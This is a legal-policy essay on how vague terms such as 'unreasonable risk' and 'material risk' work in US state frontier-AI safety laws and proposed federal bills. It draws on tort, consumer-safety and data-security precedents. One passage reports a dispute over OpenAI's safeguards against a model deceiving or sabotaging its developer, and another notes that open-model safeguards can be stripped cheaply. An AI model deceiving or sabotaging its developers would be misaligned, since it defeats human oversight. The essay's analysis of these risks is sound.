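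Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, argued in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (Lawfare, 2025) that researchers and companies had proposed many protections but had not reached a consensus. The act would have left state judges to choose among them. Frazier, who once clerked at the Montana Supreme Court, thinks such judges often lack technical training and that later courts might follow their early mistakes. The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source developers, also complained that the bill had no clear standards for satisfactory procedures and safeguards.

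Courts can apply a reasonableness standard even when there is no settled industry practice to follow. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. An AI developer therefore cannot be sure that doing what other developers do will be enough.

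The premise has also become less true. In August 2025, the RAISE Act's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow a European code of practice (Gounardes, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, 2025). By 2026, the findings of the amended act described published safety frameworks as an industry best practice (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). This suggests agreement that a company should have a safety plan, but not yet about which safeguards are good enough.

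**There is no agreed way to measure the risk.** Frazier also asks how a company can establish before release that a model poses no unreasonable risk, when the model may behave in unexpected ways. He predicts that companies will write ever longer test reports that amount to "accountability theatre". The Reason Foundation objected that the bill had no "metrics, or probability thresholds". Adding a threshold would have met that objection, but companies would still have faced Frazier's problem of showing before release that a model met it.

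Uncertainty about the size of the risk would often help the developer in court. The attorney general would have to prove that the risk was unreasonable, normally by showing that this was more likely than not. That would be hard if nobody could tell whether the chance of harm was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. But the company has to decide whether to release a model long before any trial, and it might hold back a useful one to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win.

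In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), the computer scientist Andrew Ng asked how developers were supposed to list the harms a model might reasonably cause when leading researchers were not sure themselves. The AI Alliance called it an "untested" idea that developers could reasonably foresee and prevent harmful uses by others. Foreseeability is one of the oldest ideas in negligence law, but courts have rarely, if ever, applied it to a company that publishes a model for anyone to download and change.

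Such a company has fewer precautions to choose from. Brookings noted in 2024 that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If that is still possible, a filter barely lowers the risk from a determined attacker, and the formula does not require a developer to add one. The developer must still decide whether to release the model at all. A jury could find that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was unreasonable, so open-source developers had more reason than others to fear the standard.

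In a letter about an earlier draft of the bill, Ng imagined a developer who adopts safeguards that seem reasonable, and an aggressive prosecutor who convinces a jury years later that they were not. Legislators later removed that draft's penalty of perjury for false safety certificates, but the worry about hindsight applies equally to the final bill.

The law requires a jury to judge the company by what it knew or should have known at the time, but people find this difficult. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and three-quarters thought the flood too unlikely to justify it. Other participants were told that the flood had happened, and most of them judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Instructions to resist hindsight made no significant difference. This is good evidence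 for Ng's worry, although the worry applies to surgeons and carmakers as much as to AI companies.

Both bills would have given developers some protection by requiring them to keep detailed records of their safety tests. A company could use those records to show a jury what it knew on the day of release. The records might also hurt the company if they included an engineer's warning about the attack that later happened.

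Frazier concluded that the RAISE Act risked creating a "liability lottery". He also expected an understaffed attorney general's office to sue smaller companies rather than the largest, which have better lawyers. That prediction may be too pessimistic, because New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). However, the unit will enforce the amended act, which no longer includes a test of whether a model's risk is unreasonable.

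Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark singled out the RAISE Act's definition of "safety incident", though his criticism of the bill is often grouped with these arguments. In a June 2025 post on X, quoted by the Reason Foundation, Clark called the bill "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions". The "safety incident" definition, together with the 72-hour deadline, could make companies report too much. Clark also worried about multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations and wanted companies to have a chance to correct a deficient plan before the state acted. Bores replied that courts usually keep the highest fines for severe violations and that a right to correct violations first would make the law toothless. Legislators could have met most of Clark's complaints without changing "unreasonable risk".

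### Does tort law already impose the duty?

Supporters answered that developers already have to meet this standard. Anyone who carelessly injures someone can face a negligence lawsuit, and companies in every industry operate without a list of everything that reasonable care requires. Brookings argues that SB 1047 mostly clarified an existing duty, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* claims that the bill was clearer than ordinary tort law. That claim seems fair, since the bill listed four considerations for judging reasonable care and told developers to consider industry best practices and federal guidance.

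The reply is weaker as a defense of the release bans, because a negligence lawsuit normally requires an injury. Under New York's June 2025 bill, the attorney general could have sought $10 million from a company that released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if nobody was hurt. SB 1047 was closer to tort law, because its main penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

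How far the existing duty extends is also uncertain. California's courts have held the owners of a bulldozer liable for what trespassers did with it, but refused to hold a car owner liable in a similar case. No high court has decided whether an AI model is more like the bulldozer or the car. A statute that imposed the duty on developers would have settled that question, so it might have increased their liability as well as clarified it.

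Precedent also helps less than supporters suggest. Drivers know roughly what reasonable care means because courts have decided thousands of cases about speeding, worn brakes and icy roads. Decisions about frontier models will accumulate much more slowly. A judge can learn from centuries of negligence law what question to ask about a model, but not how many virology tests are enough.

Supporters sometimes explained the terms badly. The *Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This definition is circular, so a developer could learn nothing from it. The common-law test, which weighs the risk against the usefulness of the activity, would have been a better explanation.

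None of this makes the phrase unconstitutional. In *Nash*, the Supreme Court allowed criminal liability to depend on a jury's judgment about a matter of degree, and courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that impose civil penalties on businesses. Whether "reasonable care" is definite enough in an AI statute is now at issue in a lawsuit over Colorado's law.

### Cars, pool slides and juicers

Encode, an advocacy group that supported the RAISE Act, answered the charge of vagueness by saying that standards like "unreasonable risk" are "well understood in existing law". It also pointed out that makers of cars, drugs and airplanes assess risks without being able to identify every one. Congress used the phrase "unreasonable risk" in laws on vehicle safety in 1966, consumer products in 1972 and toxic chemicals in 1976.

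Courts have applied "unreasonable risk" using a test much like the Hand formula. In the 1970s the Consumer Product Safety Commission required warning signs on swimming pool slides because some people had been paralyzed after sliding headfirst into shallow water. In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC* (1978), a federal appeals court reviewed the rule by weighing the severity and likelihood of the injury against the burden of regulation. The court set the requirement aside because the risk was about 1 in 10 million, lower than the risk of being killed by lightning, and the commission had little evidence that the signs would work.

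The commission could at least count the injuries from slides, so a better comparison for AI is *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC* (1983), about a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. The commission had banned the foam from homes and schools after estimating that it might give cancer to up to 51 people in a million. The estimate depended heavily on one experiment with 240 rats, and the court observed that the predicted risk would have changed drastically if 20 fewer rats had developed tumors. The court had no trouble with the meaning of "unreasonable risk", but it did not believe the estimate and struck down the ban for lack of evidence.

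In these cases an agency first turned the phrase into a specific rule, which companies then had to follow. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, companies would have had to apply the phrase themselves. This difference undermines the popular comparison to car safety. Gounardes (2025) made it when the New York Senate passed the RAISE Act, asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. But federal regulations specify which seats need belts and how strong the belts must be, so a carmaker doesn't have to guess whether a reasonable company would install them. Seatbelts are therefore a better argument for rules than for standards.

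Companies do sometimes have to apply the phrase directly. A manufacturer must tell the commission immediately if it learns that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. In *United States v. Mirama Enterprises* (2004), a federal appeals court upheld a $300,000 penalty against a company that had not promptly reported more than 20 complaints about shattering juicers, some of which had cut people. That duty resembles the AI bills more closely than seatbelt rules do. However, a frontier developer might have to judge the risk from test scores alone, without the kind of complaints the juicer company had received.

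"Unreasonable risk" has also had more than one meaning in chemical regulation. In 1991 an appeals court threw out most of a federal ban on asbestos, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly weighed the costs. Congress changed the law in 2016, and the agency must now decide whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering costs. Under the older meaning, a very useful chemical could be more dangerous than a less useful one before its risk counted as unreasonable. Encode is right that courts know how to apply the phrase, but legislators would have done well to say which meaning they intended.

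### Hotels, hackers and "reasonable" security

Data security is probably the closest comparison to AI safety. The technology changes quickly, the harm usually comes from criminals outside the company, and no company can keep every attacker out. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores argued that New York had already solved a similar problem with minimum standards for cybersecurity. One New York law requires businesses to have "reasonable safeguards" for private information but also lists what a reasonable program includes, such as training employees and choosing someone to run it. The RAISE Act had no comparable list of safeguards for dangerous capabilities.

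Federal law is less specific. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices data security under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices and does not mention computers. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they stole payment details from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what security the law required.

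In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected that argument. Because the law was civil, Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that a court could find its conduct unfair. The statutory test is whether a practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The court said a company could apply this test by comparing the probability and size of the harm with the cost of better security. It accepted that some cases would be borderline, but held that a company is not entitled to a law precise enough to remove them all.

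This strongly supports the AI bills, because the court treated a cost-benefit comparison much like Hand's as adequate notice. But Wyndham's was not a borderline case. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewalls at critical points in its network and had left some default passwords unchanged, and it had been hacked twice before the third attack. The FTC had also published a data security guide and earlier complaints against other companies. The first frontier developer to face an "unreasonable risk" claim would have had fewer such warnings, and might have had a much better defense of its conduct.

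In another data-security case, *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a different appeals court ruled against the government. An employee of LabMD, a medical testing company, had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal information of about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. The court canceled the order for holding the company to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

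The court assumed that careless data security could be unlawful under the statute, so *LabMD* does not contradict *Wyndham*. It objected to the order because, if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, each side would bring an expert with a different idea of a reasonable program, and the order would give the judge no basis for choosing between them. This matters for AI because both bills let the attorney general ask for injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. An order to "take reasonable care" might fail for the same reason, while an order to keep a certain model offline until it passed a named test would be much less open to that objection.

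### "Foreseeable and material risk"

The definitions of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and its copies require a "foreseeable and material risk" rather than an "unreasonable" one. Judging whether a risk is unreasonable means weighing it against something, such as the cost of a precaution or the benefits of the model. SB 53's wording leaves out that half of the Hand formula, so a risk can be foreseeable and material however useful the model is and however much the developer has spent on safeguards.

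Suppose a model still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion harm after the developer has taken every precaution worth its cost. If the model's benefits are large, releasing it is reasonable, even though the risk may well be material. Under SB 53, the developer could then release the model, but its safety framework would have to address the risk, and the developer could not mislead the public about it.

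"Foreseeable" probably excludes very little. In negligence law, a company has to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it will happen. The statute lists the kinds of harm that legislators fear, so a developer could hardly claim that nobody had thought of them. Still, the word could matter in an unusual case. Suppose a model helps someone make a toxin through a kind of chemistry that no expert had believed possible, and 60 people die. The developer could argue that the risk was not foreseeable, so the deaths were not a materialized catastrophic risk and it had no duty to report them as one. But it would be arguing this after the deaths, when hindsight would count against it.

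It is also unclear who must be able to foresee the risk. A company's private tests may show a danger that outsiders could not know about. Since the law mostly concerns what companies should find out and disclose, a court would probably ask what a careful developer with those test results would have foreseen.

"Material" matters more, and securities law offers a way to apply it to risks. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court had to decide when merger talks that might fail were material to investors. It held that this depends on both the probability of the event and its size. By that method, a small chance of a huge disaster can be material, though the Court set no number. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 50 deaths might count, and a 1 in 10 million chance probably would not, but the law sets no cutoff between them.

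The framework duty makes the phrase harder to apply by adding another layer of possibility. A developer must describe how it identifies capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. Read literally, that covers capabilities that might create a chance of harm. This breadth may not matter much for a duty to write and publish a plan, since a company can include a doubtful risk with little effort. It would have mattered much more if the same words had decided whether the company could release its model.

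### Why New York dropped its ban

Like SB 1047, New York's June 2025 bill went further than SB 53 by forbidding a large developer to deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described this in October 2025 as a way to make companies act on their own test results. The bill's text was broader, because it applied whether or not the company's tests had found the risk. Transformer also quoted Ranjit Singh of the research group Data & Society, who thought much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", as with many other laws.

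Governor Hochul negotiated an amendment with lawmakers that removed the ban, and she signed it in March 2026. She began with a proposal almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if lawmakers did not accept a replacement. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a new state office and a requirement that companies describe in detail how they "handle" risks, where California's law uses the word "approach".

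Her stated reason was partly vagueness. Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote her approval message in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. In it, she complained of inadequate specificity, then promised "certain clarifications", including frameworks with standardized criteria. The quoted passage does not mention the release ban or the phrase "unreasonable risk".

Other evidence points to pressure from industry. Transformer found that one group opposing the bill, the American Innovators Network, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other state bills. Berman and Oberfield also credit technology companies with persuading the governor to soften the bill. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, write that Hochul gave no public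 explanation for moving toward California's law, and suggest she thought it less likely to provoke the industry. They overlook the approval message, but they may be right about her main motive.

The outcome fits the industry explanation better than the vagueness one. If vagueness had been the only problem, lawmakers could have kept the ban and defined "unreasonable risk", for example by stating whether a model's benefits count. Instead they removed the ban, cut the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million and replaced "materially enabled" with "materially contribute", which is no more specific. A wish to match California's law would also explain all these changes, and the public record doesn't show how much weight Hochul gave each reason.

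Reasonable care still matters for developers in New York. In the amended act, the New York State Legislature declares that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This is a finding, so the attorney general cannot fine anyone for ignoring it. But the act preserves all of developers' duties under other laws, including negligence law. After a disaster, the victims could sue, and a jury might have to decide whether the developer should have bought the $500,000 filter.

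## Leaving the detail to company plans, auditors and agencies

After a disaster, a jury may have to decide whether it was "reasonable" for a developer not to buy the $500,000 filter. The three state laws let other people settle some of the detail in advance. Each large frontier developer sets its own danger thresholds in a published plan. Illinois requires an outside auditor to check whether the company follows its plan, and New York has given a new state office the power to write rules. Members of Congress have proposed letting federal officials block a model.

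### Thresholds that the company sets

SB 53 does not specify how capable a model must be before it "could pose" a catastrophic risk. The developer has to choose thresholds, publish them in its frontier AI framework, describe what it does when a model crosses them, and follow the framework. Under the text in AGORA's archive, breaking its own framework can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, the same as failing to publish one.

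Lawmakers added the thresholds in committee in July 2025. According to the California Assembly analysis from that month, the bill would also have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and document what they did about it. The enacted law instead requires summaries of the company's risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under its framework.

To see how this helps with vagueness, suppose a company makes two promises in its framework. It will test whether a model helps novices with a harmless virology task. If novices with the model succeed at least 20 percentage points more often than novices with a search engine, it will not release the model without a filter that blocks 99% of test questions about growing dangerous viruses. The tests show a gain of 26 points, and the company releases the model with a filter that blocks 97% of the questions.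 Anyone can see that the company has violated its framework without deciding whether the risk was "material".

The company could hardly claim it lacked fair notice of a promise its own staff wrote. The attorney general also has less room for arbitrary enforcement, because the state must identify a particular promise and show that the company broke it.

Real frameworks are less exact. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. It defined a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it compared the model with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

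Fixing the year settles which tools a new model should be compared with, which "materially contribute" leaves open. Suppose the attacker's chance of success is 5% with a new model, 4% with the tools already available, and 3% if those tools include no chatbot. Useful chatbots arrived after 2021, so OpenAI's baseline would be 3%, and the model would add two percentage points. A fixed baseline also captures the total when several companies each add a little risk. If five models each add one point, raising the attacker's chance from 4% to 9%, the fifth adds only one point compared with the tools available the day before its release, but six compared with those of 2021.

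"Meaningful" is no more definite than "material", so OpenAI's clause still doesn't settle whether two points are too many. But it does specify what to measure, and *Nash* and *Cohen Grocery* suggest that courts accept uncertainty about the amount more readily than uncertainty about what is being measured.

The same document defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. SB 53's threshold is 51 people or just over $1 billion. OpenAI wrote that version before the law passed, and a framework under SB 53 has to cover the smaller catastrophes too. A company that kept the larger figures could follow its plan fully without addressing most of the harms in the statute.

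Companies can also write ambiguous rules for themselves. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" for cybersecurity. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work alone for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but denied breaking the law.

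A court would probably have less sympathy for a company confused by its own framework than for one confused by a statute. In contract cases, judges often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, because that party could have made it clear. The same reasoning applies to a framework, even though it isn't a contract. SB 53 excuses false or misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for a company that misreads its own framework and breaks it.

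### A plan that promises nothing

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that SB 53 could demand too little of companies, while critics of vague terms usually worry that they could demand too much. The group argues that a large company could publish a framework admitting that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. A company could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its framework without it. If a company discovers that a model already on the market poses a substantial catastrophic risk, the law does not require it to reduce that risk.

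The group is mostly right about the text. The act requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including applying safeguards based on its risk assessments. The attorney general could argue that a framework with no safeguards is not a "compliant document". The company would answer that it had described its approach, which is to apply none. New York's requirement for detail would rule out a one-line answer, but a detailed description of very limited safeguards might still comply.

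No large developer is likely to publish such a framework, because its customers and employees would read it. A more realistic worry is that the penalty encourages vague promises. A company that promises a 99% filter breaks the law if its filter reaches only 97%, but it probably wouldn't if it had promised "appropriate filtering", so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. The uncertainty would then move from the statute into the company's plan, where the vagueness doctrine wouldn't help because it applies to laws, not corporate documents.

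A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the act also doesn't specify which version binds the developer in the meantime. Suppose a company lowers its filter standard from 99% to 95% on a Monday, releases a model with a 97% filter on Tuesday, and publishes the change three weeks later. The company would argue that it complied with the framework in force on Tuesday. The attorney general would argue that only a published framework counts, because the law is meant to let the public see what the company has promised. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, but legislators could remove the ambiguity by making a change take effect only on publication.

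Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that California has no systematic way to find out whether companies keep their promises. The state has to rely on whistleblowers, news reports and the attorney general's suspicions. In the filter example, outsiders would know what the company promised but not that its filter blocked only 97% of the questions.

### What can an auditor check?

Illinois relies on a yearly audit, which begins in 2028. The text that the Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, lets the auditor see unredacted documents and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. It can also restrict how the auditor works, for example by allowing documents to be read only at the developer's premises and without taking notes.

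The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties and describe any "material deviations". The report's usefulness depends heavily on the framework. Suppose three companies have the same 97% filter but made different promises.

| Promise in the framework | What the auditor finds | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The filter will block 99% of test questions | It blocks 97% | The company broke its promise |
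| The company will use appropriate filtering | The filter blocks 97% | Depends on what the auditor thinks appropriate |
| The company will consider whether to use a filter | Minutes of a ten-minute discussion | The company kept its promise |

The third company gets the best report, although its filter is no better than the others. An auditor can establish facts that outsiders cannot, such as the test results and whether anyone read them before release. But the act calls for an opinion on compliance, and gives the auditor no separate standard for judging whether the company's thresholds are too high.

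Financial auditors don't have this problem to the same degree. An accountant who certifies that a company's accounts are fair checks them against long, detailed accounting rules that the company did not write. Frontier AI has no equivalent rules yet. Under the Illinois act, auditors must follow best practices and "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting.

For reports on matters other than financial statements, American accountants' professional standards require criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. An accountant asked to certify that filtering was "appropriate" could refuse to give an opinion until the company defined the word. If auditors of AI companies adopt the same rule, developers would have a reason to write measurable promises, which would partly offset the incentive the penalties give them to write vague ones. But the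 act doesn't require auditors to be accountants, and a developer could look for a less strict auditor.

"Substantially complied" also leaves room for judgment. If a company kept 39 of the 40 commitments in its framework, the one it broke could be to update a web page on time or to filter questions about viruses. An auditor who only counted commitments would treat these two failures the same. A sensible auditor would consider how much danger the failure creates, which requires forming a view of catastrophic risk.

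In the Senate's text, the audit covers the section on frameworks, model reports and misleading statements, but not the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the act's obligations. A company that fails to hire an auditor faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A bad report does not bring a penalty by itself, but the attorney general can use it to decide what to investigate. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

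### Which agencies can define the terms?

An agency with rulemaking power could settle the meaning of a statutory term for everyone, which neither a company nor its auditor can do. The states have given their agencies very different powers.

| Agency | What it can do about unclear terms |
|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Make regulations accepting a federal standard for incident reporting in place of the state's |
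| California Department of Technology | Recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Make rules to carry out any part of the act; consider further reporting and publication duties |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Accept a federal standard that also requires outside audits; recommend changes to the act |

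New York's agency is the only one with a general power to make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine says California's agency has no such broad authority, and expects New York's Department of Financial Services to take a leading role, as it did in cybersecurity. Since 2017 the department's cybersecurity regulation has required banks and insurers to take specific steps, such as testing their systems with simulated attacks and reporting incidents within 72 hours, so a bank can look up much of what good security means in New York.

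The new office could do the same for parts of the RAISE Act. It could set a 30-day limit for a "single incident", or list which injuries are "serious". Under *Hoffman Estates*, such a rule would also help the state defend the act against a vagueness challenge.

The steps reported so far are administrative. Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT, opened its online portal on November 10. EconoTimes reported that the attorney general's enforcement unit followed a week later. Large frontier developers must register with the office by January 1, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). They now have a place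 to file their reports but still have to work out for themselves what a "single incident" is.

Spangler also reports that Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". If she meant that the office could require them by rule, a developer would have a good argument against it. The New York State Legislature's amendment lets the office make rules "to implement the provisions of this article". Those provisions deal with plans, reports and disclosure, and none requires a particular safeguard. The clause mentions possible additional duties, but they too concern reporting and publication.

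New York's courts have stopped agencies from going beyond such limits. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. The legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on the issue, and the council had made its own compromise between health and business interests. A rule restoring the ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk would look even harder to defend, because the legislature passed that ban and then repealed it. The office can clarify the existing terms, but it probably can't use them to restore the duties that lawmakers removed.

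### California's gap

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power to make rules, but the final version replaced this with recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature. As a result, no state agency has clear authority to issue a binding definition of "single incident", "materially contribute" or "catastrophic risk".

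Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, urges state officials to resolve ambiguities in several California AI laws before enforcement begins. Otherwise, Curl argues, companies will guess, courts will issue conflicting rulings, and clarity will come only after years of lawsuits. For SB 53, he focuses on "frontier model", which looks like one of the act's clearest terms because its definition depends on a number.

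Suppose Airbnb adapts Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, to answer customers' questions. The act counts the computing used for the original training as well as for later changes. If the total exceeds 10^26 operations, Airbnb might become a frontier developer even if its own changes used very little computing. Curl notes that Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing it used to train Qwen, so Airbnb and the state may both be unable to tell whether the model exceeds the threshold, even though the threshold itself is precise.

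Curl proposes counting all the computing but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. That would replace an awkward rule with a standard, since someone would have to decide what "substantial" means. He also assumes that the Department of Technology can update the definition, but the department can only recommend changes, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027.

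Officials can still publish guidance, and the attorney general could announce when the state would sue. That would help companies plan, but guidance has less force than a rule. California law generally forbids agencies to enforce a guideline of general application unless they have adopted it as a formal regulation, after giving the public a chance to comment. Companies need details such as a 30-day test for incidents, but a bulletin that adds one is legally riskier than a bulletin that only explains the statute.

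*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends leaving much of the detail to companies. It argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to be sure which safety measures work, and that companies have most of the expertise. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices and lets the government check their claims. The resulting evidence can then support better laws. On this view, leaving a term open is partly a way to learn, because regulators can compare the different thresholds that companies set.

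The argument is stronger for California's law than it would have been for SB 1047. Regulators can learn from an unwise threshold at fairly low cost to the company if the law mainly requires it to publish and follow a plan, but under a law that bans unreasonable risk, the company may have to spend heavily to find out what the term means. The argument still depends on the checking, and the report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

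The report also lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California has to make as it puts the law into practice. The state can influence that choice through guidance or by suing over a thin framework. It has no clear power to order a company to include a percentage. (Some of the people involved now work on opposite sides of the question. Michael Chen, a member of the writing group, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.)

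Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see them. The office's first annual report on incidents is due from January 1, 2027. In it, the office could give companies some idea of what "catastrophic risk" means in practice by describing, without identifying anyone, which reports it thought fell under the law and which did not.

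In Illinois, the emergency agency's main power over standards is to accept a federal standard in place of the state's. The Senate's text contains no general power to make rules, so nobody would have clear authority to tell a developer what "single incident" means.

### Federal bills that would let officials block a model

All three state laws now let the company decide whether to release a model. In 2026, members of Congress put forward three main proposals that would let the federal government stop a dangerous model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but none has become law.

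A law that lets an official block a model's release needs a trigger, which is the finding the official must make first. A vague trigger is less unfair to a company than a vague ban. Under SB 1047, a developer could have released a model in good faith and learned years later that the risk had been unreasonable. Under a blocking law, the company can go ahead until it receives an order that names its model. It might disagree with the order, but it would know exactly what to do. Fair warning is the main question for business regulation under *Hoffman Estates*, so a blocking law should be easier to defend against a vagueness challenge than a ban enforced by later penalties.

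Officials could still enforce the law arbitrarily. A company might spend $1 billion training a model before an official decides that it is too dangerous to sell. If the law is vague about when officials can block a model, the company cannot estimate that risk before training, and a hostile official could block the model for unrelated reasons.

The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would use outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would set standards and licensing requirements for those evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). This addresses a weakness of the Illinois audit, where no public body approves the auditor. Trahan's later revision does not set binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer. A license would therefore show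 that an evaluator is competent, but whoever decides to block a model would still have to judge how much risk is too much.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This gives companies very clear notice, because a developer without approval knows that it cannot release. It also shifts the burden of proof to the company. When nobody knows the probability of harm *p*, the developer benefits if the government has to prove its case, but the model stays off the market if the company has to show that *p* is below the legal threshold *t*. American drug companies already have to prove their case before they can sell. That system is workable partly because the Food and Drug Administration has spent decades explaining which trials it expects, and a new AI regulator would start without that record.

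The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A numerical limit would need a measure of capability, such as a benchmark score. Scores are easy to measure, but companies can train for a particular test and models may soon reach its maximum. A ban on "rapid" growth would stay applicable for longer, but companies would have to guess how fast is too fast.

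Anthropic's draft bill, which it had been circulating to lawmakers before Politico published it in October, would make blocking a model much harder. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model poses a risk, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public.

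The last requirement makes clear that a model's benefits count, a point that SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act left open. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. A judge would not ignore the subject, because the department would already have had to show some danger. But Calvin's point matters if the judge treats danger as a yes-or-no question. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion harm and a model with a 1 in 10 chance of the same harm might both count as risky, though their expected losses are $1 million and $100 million. A judge who then weighed only the harm from blocking each model would ignore that difference.

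The draft would also leave the meaning of danger to individual judges because, Hashim reports, it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. One judge might look at how much a model helps a novice, and another at whether rival models already give the same help. Judges differed in roughly this way over sugar prices before *Cohen Grocery*. Appeals courts could resolve the disagreement, but only after several cases, and meanwhile the draft would override state laws such as SB 53.

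However, a court hearing does protect a company from an official with a grudge. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of being targeted by the executive branch. Fear of being targeted is reasonable, but a less drastic remedy would let the department write the standard in advance and have the court check that it applied the standard honestly. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

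### How far do courts defer to an agency?

An agency's definition gives companies certainty only if courts accept it. From 1984, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's reasoning if they find it persuasive.

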